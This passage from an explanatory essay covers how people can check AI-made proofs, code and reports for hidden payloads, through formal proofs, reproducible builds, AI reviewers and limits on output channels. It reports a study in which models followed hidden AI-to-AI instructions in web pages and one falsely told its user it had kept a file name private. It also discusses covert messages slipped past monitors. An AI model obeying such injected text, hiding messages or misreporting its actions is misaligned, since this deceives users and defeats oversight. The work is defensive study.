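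The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct based on four checks. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had carefully vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Under this one-line definition, the hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes the point 1, where the function is infinite.

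For the second, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

The third check established that the code proves exactly this statement. The communities put the official statement in a separate file, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code. Sutherland also listed the proof's axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. An author could add the conclusion itself as an axiom, but this proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

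Finally, several programs written in different programming languages checked the raw proof. The proof is about 62 gigabytes, and one checker, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why he wrote con-leche. Every Lean proof must pass a small trusted program called the kernel. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found a number of them in the kernel and other checkers. Some users began to worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has seen models attempt this only when explicitly asked to.

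A proof can carry a payload too, because compiling Lean source may run code that its author put there. Anthropic had earlier asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. Buzzard writes on his blog, Xena, that he first isolated the code from the rest of his machine, since AI-written code could in theory delete all his files (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). The final checks of the Riemann proof avoided this danger by running on the exported proof steps, which contain no executable code.

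The certificate covers only the truth of the theorem. Seventeen million lines have ample space for a message to an outside reader, for example in the choice of names, and such a message would not affect the proof's validity.

### When the statement is the weak point

Even in mathematics, the statement being proved can be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems in them that come with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had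 accepted the code could easily assume so.

Some theorem statements also take far more reading to check than the Riemann hypothesis. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. In Xena, Buzzard says he has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the important ones.

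Software usually has no accepted statement to prove. Nobody has written down exactly what counts as a supplier invoice, so nobody can yet prove that the invoice library reads every invoice correctly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the program. In one case they discuss, the head of Anthropic's coding tool asked a Claude model to describe one of the company's software kits in Lean. The exercise led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs, but it didn't show that the software was correct, because the model had written the description as well as the proofs.

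### Non-interference

A buyer who wants to exclude a payload can often avoid describing what the program should do. It may be enough to describe what the program must not do. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave an important example in 1982, called non-interference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. If P(x, s) is the public output of a program with public input x and secret input s, then

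P(x, s₁) = P(x, s₂)

for every x and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂. An observer who sees only x and the output can therefore learn nothing about the secret from them.

This five-line Python program breaks the rule:

```
def report(total, password):
    line = "Total: " + str(total)
    if password.startswith("a"):
        line = line + " "
    return line
```

The program prints the right total every time, so a tester who looked only at the totals would pass it. But if the password starts with "a", the program adds a space at the end of the line, which most readers would never notice. With a total of 90, the passwords "apple" and "zebra" give different outputs, so the program fails the definition.

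One way to prove non-interference is to label every variable as public or secret. A checker then rejects any program that copies a secret value into a public variable, or that uses a secret to decide whether to change a public one. The second rule catches the extra space. It also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that tests the password but adds the same space whatever the result.

The strict definition rules out some useful programs. A login screen has to reveal whether a password is correct, which depends on the secret. Its specification must therefore allow that one bit to escape, and whoever writes the exception must make sure it doesn't let out more.

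For the invoice library, non-interference would rule out every leak of customer records through the modelled outputs, including leaks the buyer has not thought of. It would not stop the library from deleting files or getting totals wrong. It also would not rule out a message that the AI composed itself, since such a message need not depend on any secret the library reads.

### The Anthropic and Theorem project

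The largest recent project proved something simpler, the absence of crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude turned such tests into proofs. A test covers only the inputs the program received, while the corresponding proof covers every permitted input.

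According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs for 123 libraries and establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test. A proof of this kind would rule out even a crash that occurred for only one 64-bit value.

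Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overrun a block of memory. Where Claude had to patch the code first, the proof applies to the patched version, not to copies that people installed earlier.

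The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers proved correct in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Anthropic's project took far less labour, only a few weeks, but it also proved less. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification says, while Claude's proofs show only that programs don't fail in certain ways.

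A program that copies a password to a shared folder and then exits normally would satisfy these no-crash proofs. The proofs exclude payloads that work by corrupting memory, which attackers have long used to take over programs. To rule out copying the password, somebody would have to state and prove a different property, such as non-interference.

### What the proofs leave out

Every proof about software is about a model of the machine that runs it. Anthropic and Theorem modelled a single-threaded program, which does one thing at a time, running on a RISC-V processor under Linux. OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover problems that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads other code as it starts, or when real hardware behaves unexpectedly.

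Timing is among the most common omissions from the models used in these proofs. Suppose a program compares a guessed password with the real one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct opening letters, so an attacker who times the responses accurately can find the password one letter at a time. If the model counts only the answer as output, the program can still be proved to reveal nothing beyond what a login screen must. In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 can keep programs from passing information to each other through the memory it manages, but their proof did not cover timing.

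A processor's power use and radio emissions can also reveal what it is computing. In 2018, researchers published attacks called Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the way processors predict what to do next and run instructions early. Instructions run early leave traces in the processor's fast memory, and another program can infer secrets from those traces by measuring timing. If a proof relies on a model that describes only the official result of each instruction, it can't rule out a payload that uses these traces or one built into the chip itself.

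Bugs also turn up in components that nobody has proved correct. Symbolic Software (2026), in a polemical article, describes a verified cryptographic library that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in a lower-level component it depended on. It concedes that the developer was technically accurate in saying the bug was in that component, but the distinction did not help users, whose encryption had gone wrong. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a similar case, involving a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs that programs ran correctly. The company behind SP1 Hypercube had announced a project to verify all of the system's core components. The finished work established strong security properties for certain parts, but the system still had a bug.

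Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved of which program. Keles points out that even CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4 have had bugs, despite extensive review by experts. Proving properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did, removes the risk that a compiler alters verified code, but the proofs still rely on models of the processor and of Linux, and both models need checking.

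A machine-checked proof may still leave a lot for people to check. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of compiled code from the main library of Signal, the encrypted messaging app. One of these properties is that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines that define the properties and the processor's behaviour. A reviewer can read only the trusted lines, but that is still a long read, and a single mistake in them could make a proof worthless.

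The proofs also cover only a small program built to exercise one-to-one chats, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels such as timing among the omissions. Key generation is an important omission because a payload that produced predictable keys could expose every message even if the proven code were perfect.

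### Helping people confirm a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what its users want, so people have to confirm it in other ways. In DeepMind's system, a person guides the agent that writes the specification. Other agents then search for proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if it matches the specification that the person approved, so these agents can't weaken the specification to make their work easier.

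Anthropic and Theorem started from existing tests, so they didn't have to decide for themselves what each library was supposed to do. This approach works well for crashes, because almost everyone agrees that a program should not crash. But it can't supply a rule against leaking passwords if nobody had written a test for that.

People can check a new program by comparing it with a trusted one, if one exists. OpenNET reports that the same project produced an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. This is good evidence against ordinary misunderstandings of Python, but much weaker evidence against a deliberate exception for one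 rare program, for the reasons given in the first section.

Other researchers ask users about examples, which are easier to judge than formulas. Sarah Fakhoury, Aaditya Naik and colleagues built TiCoder, a tool in which a language model proposes small tests and the user says whether each expected result is right. In a study with 15 programmers, those who used the tool were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly. For the invoice library, a similar tool might prompt the user to say whether the program may contact a tax office to look up a rate. A user who says no has stated a rule that might otherwise have gone unwritten, but this works only if the tool generates that question.

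A buyer can also test a specification by checking whether it rejects deliberately broken code. For example, someone adds a forbidden network connection to a copy of the library. If the altered copy still satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. This test exposes a specification that accidentally permits everything, but it covers only the violations that somebody thought to try.

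### The dispute over provably safe designs

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed basing AI safety on this method. People would accept designs from powerful AI only with proofs that the designs meet human specifications. The AI could be untrusted and far more intelligent than its users, because even a highly intelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem. They wanted to extend the method from software to hardware and eventually to systems that act in the physical world.

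The results of 2026 strongly support one part of the plan. In 2023 it was unclear whether AI could find proofs long enough for real software, and Claude and DeepMind's agents have now found them for programs that people use. The Riemann proof shows that people can accept an enormous AI-written argument without reading it. These successes depend on checkers without exploitable bugs. Encouragingly, Lean's users responded to the bugs of 2026 by building checkers that are themselves proved correct.

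Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof can guarantee only what happens in a model, and that nobody can write a model that fully captures the physical world. A proof about a machine that makes DNA could show that it never produces a sequence on a forbidden list. Proving that it never produces anything harmful would require an accurate formal account of what each sequence does in a living body. The 2026 results do not answer this objection, since they all concern mathematics or programs on modelled processors. The long lists of omissions in the software projects tend to support it. The objection is weaker for the invoice library, because much of what the buyer fears, such as a network connection or a changed file, happens through requests to the operating system that a model can describe quite precisely.

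In 2023, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues questioned whether people could formally verify most of the useful things they might ask a powerful AI to produce. That doubt now looks too pessimistic about mathematics and the lower layers of software. It still seems right about a business plan, a medical opinion or a persuasive essay, for which nobody has a formal definition of a good answer. User interfaces are also hard to specify formally. Keles compares software to a car, where engineers can say exactly what the engine should do but have no formula for a comfortable seat.

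Hubinger and colleagues' doubt applies mainly to proving that an output is good. Proving that it lacks a particular payload can be much easier, because a buyer can define a network connection even if they can't define a correct reading of every invoice. Such a proof isn't available for an essay, because an essay makes no requests to an operating system and any harm it does depends on who reads it.

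## Reading an artifact and rebuilding it independently

Most programs come without a proof of what they do, so a buyer who wants to know usually has someone read the code. Reading can reveal a trigger that testing would almost certainly miss, but an author who expects a review can write the code to mislead the reviewer.

### A contest for innocent-looking code

In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write C code that looks trustworthy but secretly misbehaves. Its founder, Scott Craver of Binghamton University, ran the 2015 contest with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. In The Underhanded C Contest (2015), entrants had to write the central calculation of an information barrier for warhead inspections, a function that compares the gamma-ray spectrum of an object with that of a reference warhead. The function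 had to be right in general but wrongly report a match under some unusual condition that the host country could arrange.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries, all of high quality. An entry earned more points if it was short and readable, if its trigger rarely occurred by accident, and if the fault could pass for an honest mistake when found. About a third of the entries relied on the same trick, and the judges kept most of those off the short list because the fault was too conspicuous or its trigger too unrealistic. Some other entries misbehaved only if the host interfered with the computer, for instance by changing its clock. Inspection experts told Craver that they couldn't completely rule out such tampering, because of who has custody of the machines.

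The winning program, by Linus Åkesson of Sweden, was only about 60 lines long, and its trigger required no tampering with the computer. Craver notes that a reader who misses one detail will find nothing suspicious in the rest of the program. Nuclear Threat Initiative vice president Page Stoutland warns in the organisation's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that such a program could let states take credit for disarming without doing so. The organisation adds that inspectors have no standards for writing or reviewing such software.

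The contest shows that dozens of people could write such code for a prize of $1,000. It doesn't measure how often a reviewer would be fooled, since the judges knew that every entry contained a fault. A formal proof might have exposed many of the faults, because comparing two spectra is simple enough to specify exactly.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024, somebody used the same kind of deception on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Anyone could read the code and every change to it in the project's public repository, but according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), a person looking there would have seen nothing amiss. Most of the malicious code was in the repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data.

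The instruction that activated it was not in the repository, only in the release files, the packaged copies that Linux distributions download and build. Reviewers of the repository were therefore reading slightly different code from what users received.

Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on a pre-release version of Debian, a major Linux distribution, were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published a warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), on 29 March, about a month after the first malicious release. Few distributions had adopted the malicious code by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release versions. Freund thought the developer who made the malicious changes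 was probably involved, because they had also promoted "fixes" for problems that the backdoor caused.

Nobody found the backdoor by reading the code, and it might have gone undetected much longer if it had run half a second faster.

### Thompson's compiler

A reviewer who reads the right source files can still miss a payload, because the compiler that translates them into machine code is also a program and could add one. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

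Thompson imagined a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the code that inserts the backdoor. So the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both changes from the source. From then on, the tampered compiler turns its own clean source into another tampered compiler, and no source file contains the payload.

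Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from a program they did not entirely write themselves. He added that an attacker could use other tools in the same way, down to the code built into a processor. A buyer who reads every line of the invoice library must therefore still trust whoever built the compiler.

### Reproducible builds

Most users install programs that are already compiled and have to trust that they came from the published source. Reproducible builds let outsiders check this. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a copy that is identical bit for bit.

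The maker publishes the source code and a record of the tools and settings used to build the program. Other parties, called rebuilders, set up the same environment, compile the source and compare their result with the program the maker distributes. If someone added a payload during the build, the copies differ.

Copies built without tampering often differ too. Many tools write the build time or the name of the build folder into the program, and Levsen lists these as the most common causes of a mismatch. Developers have to remove each of these causes before a mismatch is good evidence of tampering.

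Debian volunteers have worked on making packages reproducible for more than a decade. In May 2026, rebuilders could reproduce 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary PC processors in "forky", the next Debian release, and 98.3 percent of those that run on any processor. For "trixie", the release before it, the figures were 95.6 and 91.7 percent. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian would now keep out of forky any new package that nobody could reproduce and any existing package that had stopped being reproducible. Maintainers can still ask for exceptions.

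These figures come from repeating Debian's own builds as closely as possible. Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, runs a separate service that deliberately changes the build conditions to find hidden causes of variation. 95.4 percent of forky's packages passed that harder test. Gevers argues that the easier test is the one that matters to users, because it covers the programs they install.

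The record is much worse for public projects that use Docker, a tool for packaging software with everything it needs to run. In February, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised Oreofe Solarin's study of 2,000 of them. Only 56 percent could be built, and 2.7 percent of those were reproducible as they stood. Adjusting the build settings helped, but 78.7 percent of the buildable projects were still not reproducible.

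A match is only useful if somebody acts on it. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes repro-threshold, a tool that prevents a Debian system from installing any package unless a chosen number of rebuilders have confirmed it. In the demonstration, the tool requests a signed statement from each of two rebuilders before each installation. An attacker would then have to compromise Debian and both rebuilders in the same way.

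Rebuilding a program confirms only that it matches its source. Levsen points out that a reproducible build of insecure software is still insecure. In the XZ case, distributions built from the release files, so rebuilders using those files would have reproduced the backdoor and reported a match. They would have had to compare the release files with the repository to see the difference.

In a paper summarised by Reproducible Builds, Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki argue that a rebuild can't establish which tools the original builder used and may repeat a compromised build. They propose recording which files a build reads, so that outsiders can inspect the process itself. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus would instead run the compiler inside a system that produces a zero-knowledge proof that the named compiler translated the named source. The buyer then wouldn't need to rebuild the artifact,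 but the compiler itself might still insert a backdoor, as in Ken Thompson's attack.

### Checking one compiler with another

If every rebuilder uses the same tampered compiler, all the copies match and all contain the same payload. David A. Wheeler developed a test for this case, which he called diverse double-compiling. He published it in 2005, and in his 2009 dissertation he formally proved that it works.

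Call the suspect compiler A and its source code s, and let T be a second compiler from a different maker. Write C(s, X) for the program that results when compiler X translates s. The tester first confirms that A reproduces itself, so that C(s, A) = A, and then takes three steps:

1. Translate the source with the second compiler: B = C(s, T).
2. Translate the source again with the result: D = C(s, B).
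3. Compare D with A, bit for bit.

B and A will look different, because T and A translate code in different ways. But if both are faithful translations of s, they behave the same way and must produce identical output from the same input. Here both receive s, so D equals A. If A contains a payload that s does not, B and D both lack it, so the comparison fails.

T can be a poor compiler, and can even contain other payloads, as long as it translates s correctly and has no payload that would put A's payload into B. A tester can make this assumption of independence safer by repeating the test with several unrelated compilers, since the attacker would have had to tamper with all of them. Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including GCC, which is used to build much of the world's free software. Another was a small compiler that had been corrupted on purpose, and it failed the test as expected.

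If AI systems write compilers, it matters more whether unrelated ones are available. Two compilers written by the same model are poor checks on each other, because the model could have given both the same payload. One alternative is to start from something small enough for people to read in full. Reproducible Builds mentions a master's thesis by Laurent Huberdeau, who built pnut, a C compiler that can be started from readable source and any standard Unix shell.

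A successful test shows that A corresponds to s. Somebody still has to read s and the source of the invoice library, which together may be far more than people can read.

### AI models as readers

AI models can read much faster than people, but a model checking an artifact also has to tell the buyer what it finds. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 1,280 simulated sessions, each model looked up a fact for a user, such as whether a reservation was still active. In most sessions, the page with the answer also held a message from one AI to another. Some messages were harmless, and others were requests to do something the user had not allowed, such as cancelling the reservation and hiding the change.

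Half the messages were in plain text and half in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet. In half the sessions, the user had asked to hear about any messages addressed to other AI agents. The table gives the number of sessions in which the model told its user about such a message.

| Message | User had not asked | User had asked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, harmless | 2 of 128 | 116 of 128 |
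| Plain text, harmful | 16 of 128 | 127 of 128 |
| Encoded, harmless | 2 of 128 | 70 of 128 |
| Encoded, harmful | 0 of 128 | 70 of 128 |

Both the request and the choice of model made a large difference. When asked, GPT-5.6 Sol reported all 64 encoded messages, Gemini 56 and Qwen 13. Claude reported 7, but its provider's filter stopped most of its encoded sessions, so the study doesn't show what it would have done in them. The request raised reporting of harmful encoded messages by 37 to 78 percentage points, depending on how one counts the missing sessions.

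Models sometimes failed to mention a harmful request because they did not understand the code, but in other cases they plainly understood the request. Guey and colleagues verified eleven ordinary sessions with plain-text messages in which a model described the harmful request in its private notes, then gave the user a correct answer without mentioning the request. In one session, Qwen posted the user's private file name publicly, as requested in the message, and told the user that it had kept the name confidential.

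These conditions were fairly easy for the models. ROT13 is one of the best-known codes, and the models had a reason to look because the task asked for a reference number that appeared only inside the message. A payload that an author has tried to make invisible would be harder to find. A buyer who uses an AI reviewer should still ask it explicitly to report anything odd, even if it seems irrelevant to the task.

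### Measured error rates

Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by Tencent's security researchers, that compares what a skill does with its stated purpose. Software first indexes the skill's files and searches them for warning signs, such as code that reads passwords. A language model then explores the package with a few restricted tools, without running the skill, and rates it normal, suspicious or malicious.

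The team kept the procedure fixed and changed only the model. Three of the nine results show the range:

| Model | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 1.0% | 18.7% |

These results are impressive for a task with no formal specification. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 390 malicious skills and 166 harmless ones, which would mean Claude missed one malicious skill. With a sample that small, its true miss rate on similar skills could still be slightly above 1 percent.

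The larger uncertainty is how well the scanner detects skills designed to evade it. The team built the benchmark from skills in public marketplaces, so it probably contains few of these. The scanner is also open source, so an attacker could practise on it.

An artifact can also contain instructions addressed to the model that reads it, for example to ignore a file or declare the review finished. Yang and colleagues tell the model to treat everything in the package as data, and built the surrounding software so that text from a file can't add tasks or end the scan. This limits what a manipulated model can do, but the instructions could still lead it to a wrong verdict.

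### Are two reviewers with the same model independent?

A buyer can add a second reviewer to make up for these errors, but as with any repeated check, this works well only if the two reviewers' misses are independent.

Two copies of one model probably miss many of the same payloads. A second run can catch what the first missed by chance, because the model's answers vary from run to run, but it won't catch a payload that the model consistently fails to recognise. An attacker with access to the same model would look for that kind of payload. The problem is worst when the model that wrote the library also reviews it, because no other author could better predict what the reviewer will miss.

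People who work separately make some of the same mistakes too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably share some mistakes as well.

Guey and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini classify what the models in their experiment had done. The two agreed on 179 of 180 randomly chosen records about whether a model had told its user of a message to another AI. But both also labelled seven public posts as passing on the hidden message, when the logs showed that the models had carried out its instruction instead. All seven posts were of the same type, so this was one shared misreading, but a buyer who took agreement as confirmation would have accepted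 all seven wrong labels. The researchers warn that agreement between AI judges is not the same as truth.

The Tencent results suggest that changing the model changes the errors, since Gemini raised far fewer false alarms than Claude but missed more malicious skills. The published totals don't show whether Gemini also missed the one malicious skill that Claude apparently missed, so a buyer can't tell whether using both models would have caught it. Reviewers are more likely to catch each other's mistakes if they also look at different evidence. For example, one could read the invoice library's source code while another examined a log of the files the library opened, stored where the library couldn't alter it.

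## Restricting the form an artifact may take

A reviewer can report a payload only after recognising it. A buyer who doesn't want to depend on that recognition can limit the forms an artifact may take, so that it has little room for a hidden message.

### Counting the possible outputs

If a verifier accepts M different outputs, one output can carry at most log₂ M bits, including any hidden payload. A reader learns only which of the M outputs arrived, and log₂ M bits are enough to number them all. This limit holds whatever code the sender and reader have agreed on.

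An AI reviewer that may answer only "safe" or "unsafe" can send at most one bit per answer. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reports three fields, which are a tool, a priority and a decision. If the fields may come in any order, there are six possible orders, so the order alone can carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. Someone who reads the report for its meaning has no reason to notice the order. If the verifier accepts only one order, the order carries 0 bits.

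The values in the fields can still carry information, so the verifier should allow only as many as the task needs. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* describes a hypothetical AI that sends instructions for a drum in a factory. The AI would send "low" or "high" for the angle and a percentage of the safe temperature range, instead of an angle of 23.2 degrees and a temperature of 352 °C. If the factory accepts only whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are 2 × 101 = 202 possible messages, or 7.7 bits, and none can specify an unsafe temperature.

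M has to include everything an outsider can observe. If the AI reviewer may also stay silent, it has three options and can send 1.58 bits. If it can choose among eight moments to give its verdict, the timing adds three bits. The bits also add up over repeated use, as they do with an information barrier.

An output with a small capacity can still do harm. One bit is too little to carry a password, but it is enough to signal to an accomplice when to act, and a false "safe" verdict can lead the buyer to install a malicious library.

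### The active warden

When the verifier can't dictate the form in advance, it can act as an active warden and rewrite whatever arrives, as postal censors once did. Anderson and Petitcolas recount that censors deleted lovers' X's from letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

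The warden in the prisoners' problem of 1984 could also alter letters. He hoped to fool a prisoner with a forgery, so the prisoners insisted on authenticating each message. This gave them a place to hide information. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that the prisoners can use ℓ of a message's r authentication bits for a covert message and leave r − ℓ to detect forgeries. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger has about one chance in a million of succeeding. If the prisoners use ten of those bits covertly, the forger's chance rises to one in 1,024, but the visible text stays the same.

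According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden can block the hidden channel completely only if the warden understands the messages as well as the prisoners do and the content separates cleanly from whatever the prisoners can vary freely. The warden can then replace the free part with noise. If the two don't separate, the warden can only add random changes, which reduce the channel's capacity but may leave some of it. The warden also has to stop before the changes make the message useless to an honest reader.

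Random changes work well against prisoners who share no secret key. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) found that the number of errors needed to block such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent material that carries the message. A warden needs at most about ten times as many errors for a cover 100 times as long, so spreading a message over more material makes it easier to destroy.

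Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built a warden for a network firewall that had to change traffic without users noticing any loss. How much a picture can be changed unnoticed depends on human eyesight. Random noise would break an internet connection, but protocols have written specifications that define what each part of a message means, so the warden can work out which changes are harmless. They concluded that a warden can completely eliminate certain covert channels in such structured formats, with high assurance.

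### Canonical forms and fixed schemas

A warden can go further and allow only one way to write any given content, called its canonical form. The warden sorts a message's fields, rounds numbers to a fixed precision and replaces synonyms with one approved word. It rejects or removes anything outside the schema, the list of permitted fields and values. Two messages with the same content then come out identical, so the form carries no bits. The sender can no longer say anything the schema has no field for, such as that an invoice looks forged.

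Canonical forms work less well for code. A formatting tool can give the invoice library a standard layout, and another can delete the comments and rename the variables, though reviewers would lose the explanations. But the author's choice of method and the order of many instructions would remain. Anderson and Petitcolas note that IBM used the order in which a program saved and restored values in the processor as evidence in court that pirates had copied its software.

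No algorithm can reduce all programs with the same behaviour to one canonical form. If one could, comparing the forms would show whether any two programs behave alike, which Rice's theorem rules out. A canonical form must also preserve the program's behaviour, so a backdoor survives the rewriting.

### Rebuilding a file from its permitted parts

Office documents and PDFs can contain scripts as well as text. Content disarm and reconstruction removes the scripts without trying to decide which are malicious. Nexor's *Content Disarm and Reconstruction* describes the usual steps. The system first checks that the incoming file matches its declared type. It then separates text and simple images from scripts, macros, embedded objects and metadata, discards all the active or risky parts, and builds a new file from the rest.

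If the system works correctly, no script from the original reaches the reader. Users lose a spreadsheet's useful macros along with its harmful ones. The words and visible pictures still pass through, and so does any message hidden in the choice of words.

GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, treats stripping a file in this way as less secure than converting it to another format. British guidance, as Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* summarises it, recommends converting complex files into simple ones, then checking both their structure and their meaning. A simple format helps because the checking software can be simple too. Everfox, a security vendor, warns that a complex checker is itself a target, since an attacker might exploit a flaw in how it handles an invalid PDF.

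### Adding fresh randomness

Encrypted messages can't have a canonical form, because good encryption uses a new random number each time. A tampered program can choose numbers that look random but carry a secret. In 2015, Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed a defence called a cryptographic reverse firewall, which sits between the user's computer and the network and mixes its own randomness into each message.

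ElGamal encryption shows how this works. The sender turns a message m into the pair

(gʳ, m·hʳ),

where g and h are public and r is the sender's random number. The firewall picks another random number s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ, which gives

(gʳ⁺ˢ, m·hʳ⁺ˢ).

The recipient can still recover m. Because s is random and unknown to the sender, r + s is random too, and nothing the sender encoded in r gets through. The firewall uses only public values, so the user doesn't have to trust it with any secrets.

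The method doesn't reduce the usefulness of the message, but it works only when messages have a mathematical structure that lets someone else refresh the randomness, which a written report lacks. The sender still chooses the message m, so a tampered program could send the recipient a message other than the one the user typed.

### Redrawing images

An image has many details that viewers don't need. No specification lists them for removal, but a generative model can redraw the whole image. In *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023) used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They added a lot of noise to an image that might hide another, then had the model reconstruct a clean version. The method is blind, meaning the model was not trained on examples of hidden messages.

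The experiment used 1,000 pairs of small images, with one image in each pair hidden in the other, and tested three hiding methods. Cleaning counted as successful if the result had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original cover image and the hidden image recovered by the decoder had a correlation of at most 0.30 with the true one. Of the four cleaning methods tested, only a diffusion model succeeded against all three hiding methods. Against the most robust hiding method, the diffusion model left a correlation of 0.25 with the hidden image and just met the standard for the cover, while simply adding noise left a correlation of 0.50 and damaged the cover.

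Too little noise left the hidden picture visible, and too much blurred the cover. Fewer than half of the settings avoided both problems. Cleaning took about a tenth of a second for an image of 32 by 32 pixels and about two seconds for one of 128 by 128, so a large collection would take considerable time to clean.

These results don't guarantee that nothing gets through, especially since the hiding methods weren't designed to survive cleaning. In a test on sound recordings, Robinette and colleagues found that cleaning left about 44 percent of the bits hidden by one method wrong, compared with the 50 percent expected from pure guessing. If the errors are independent, each hidden bit still carries about 0.01 bits of information, so a short message could survive in a long enough recording.

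### Verifier-bound communication

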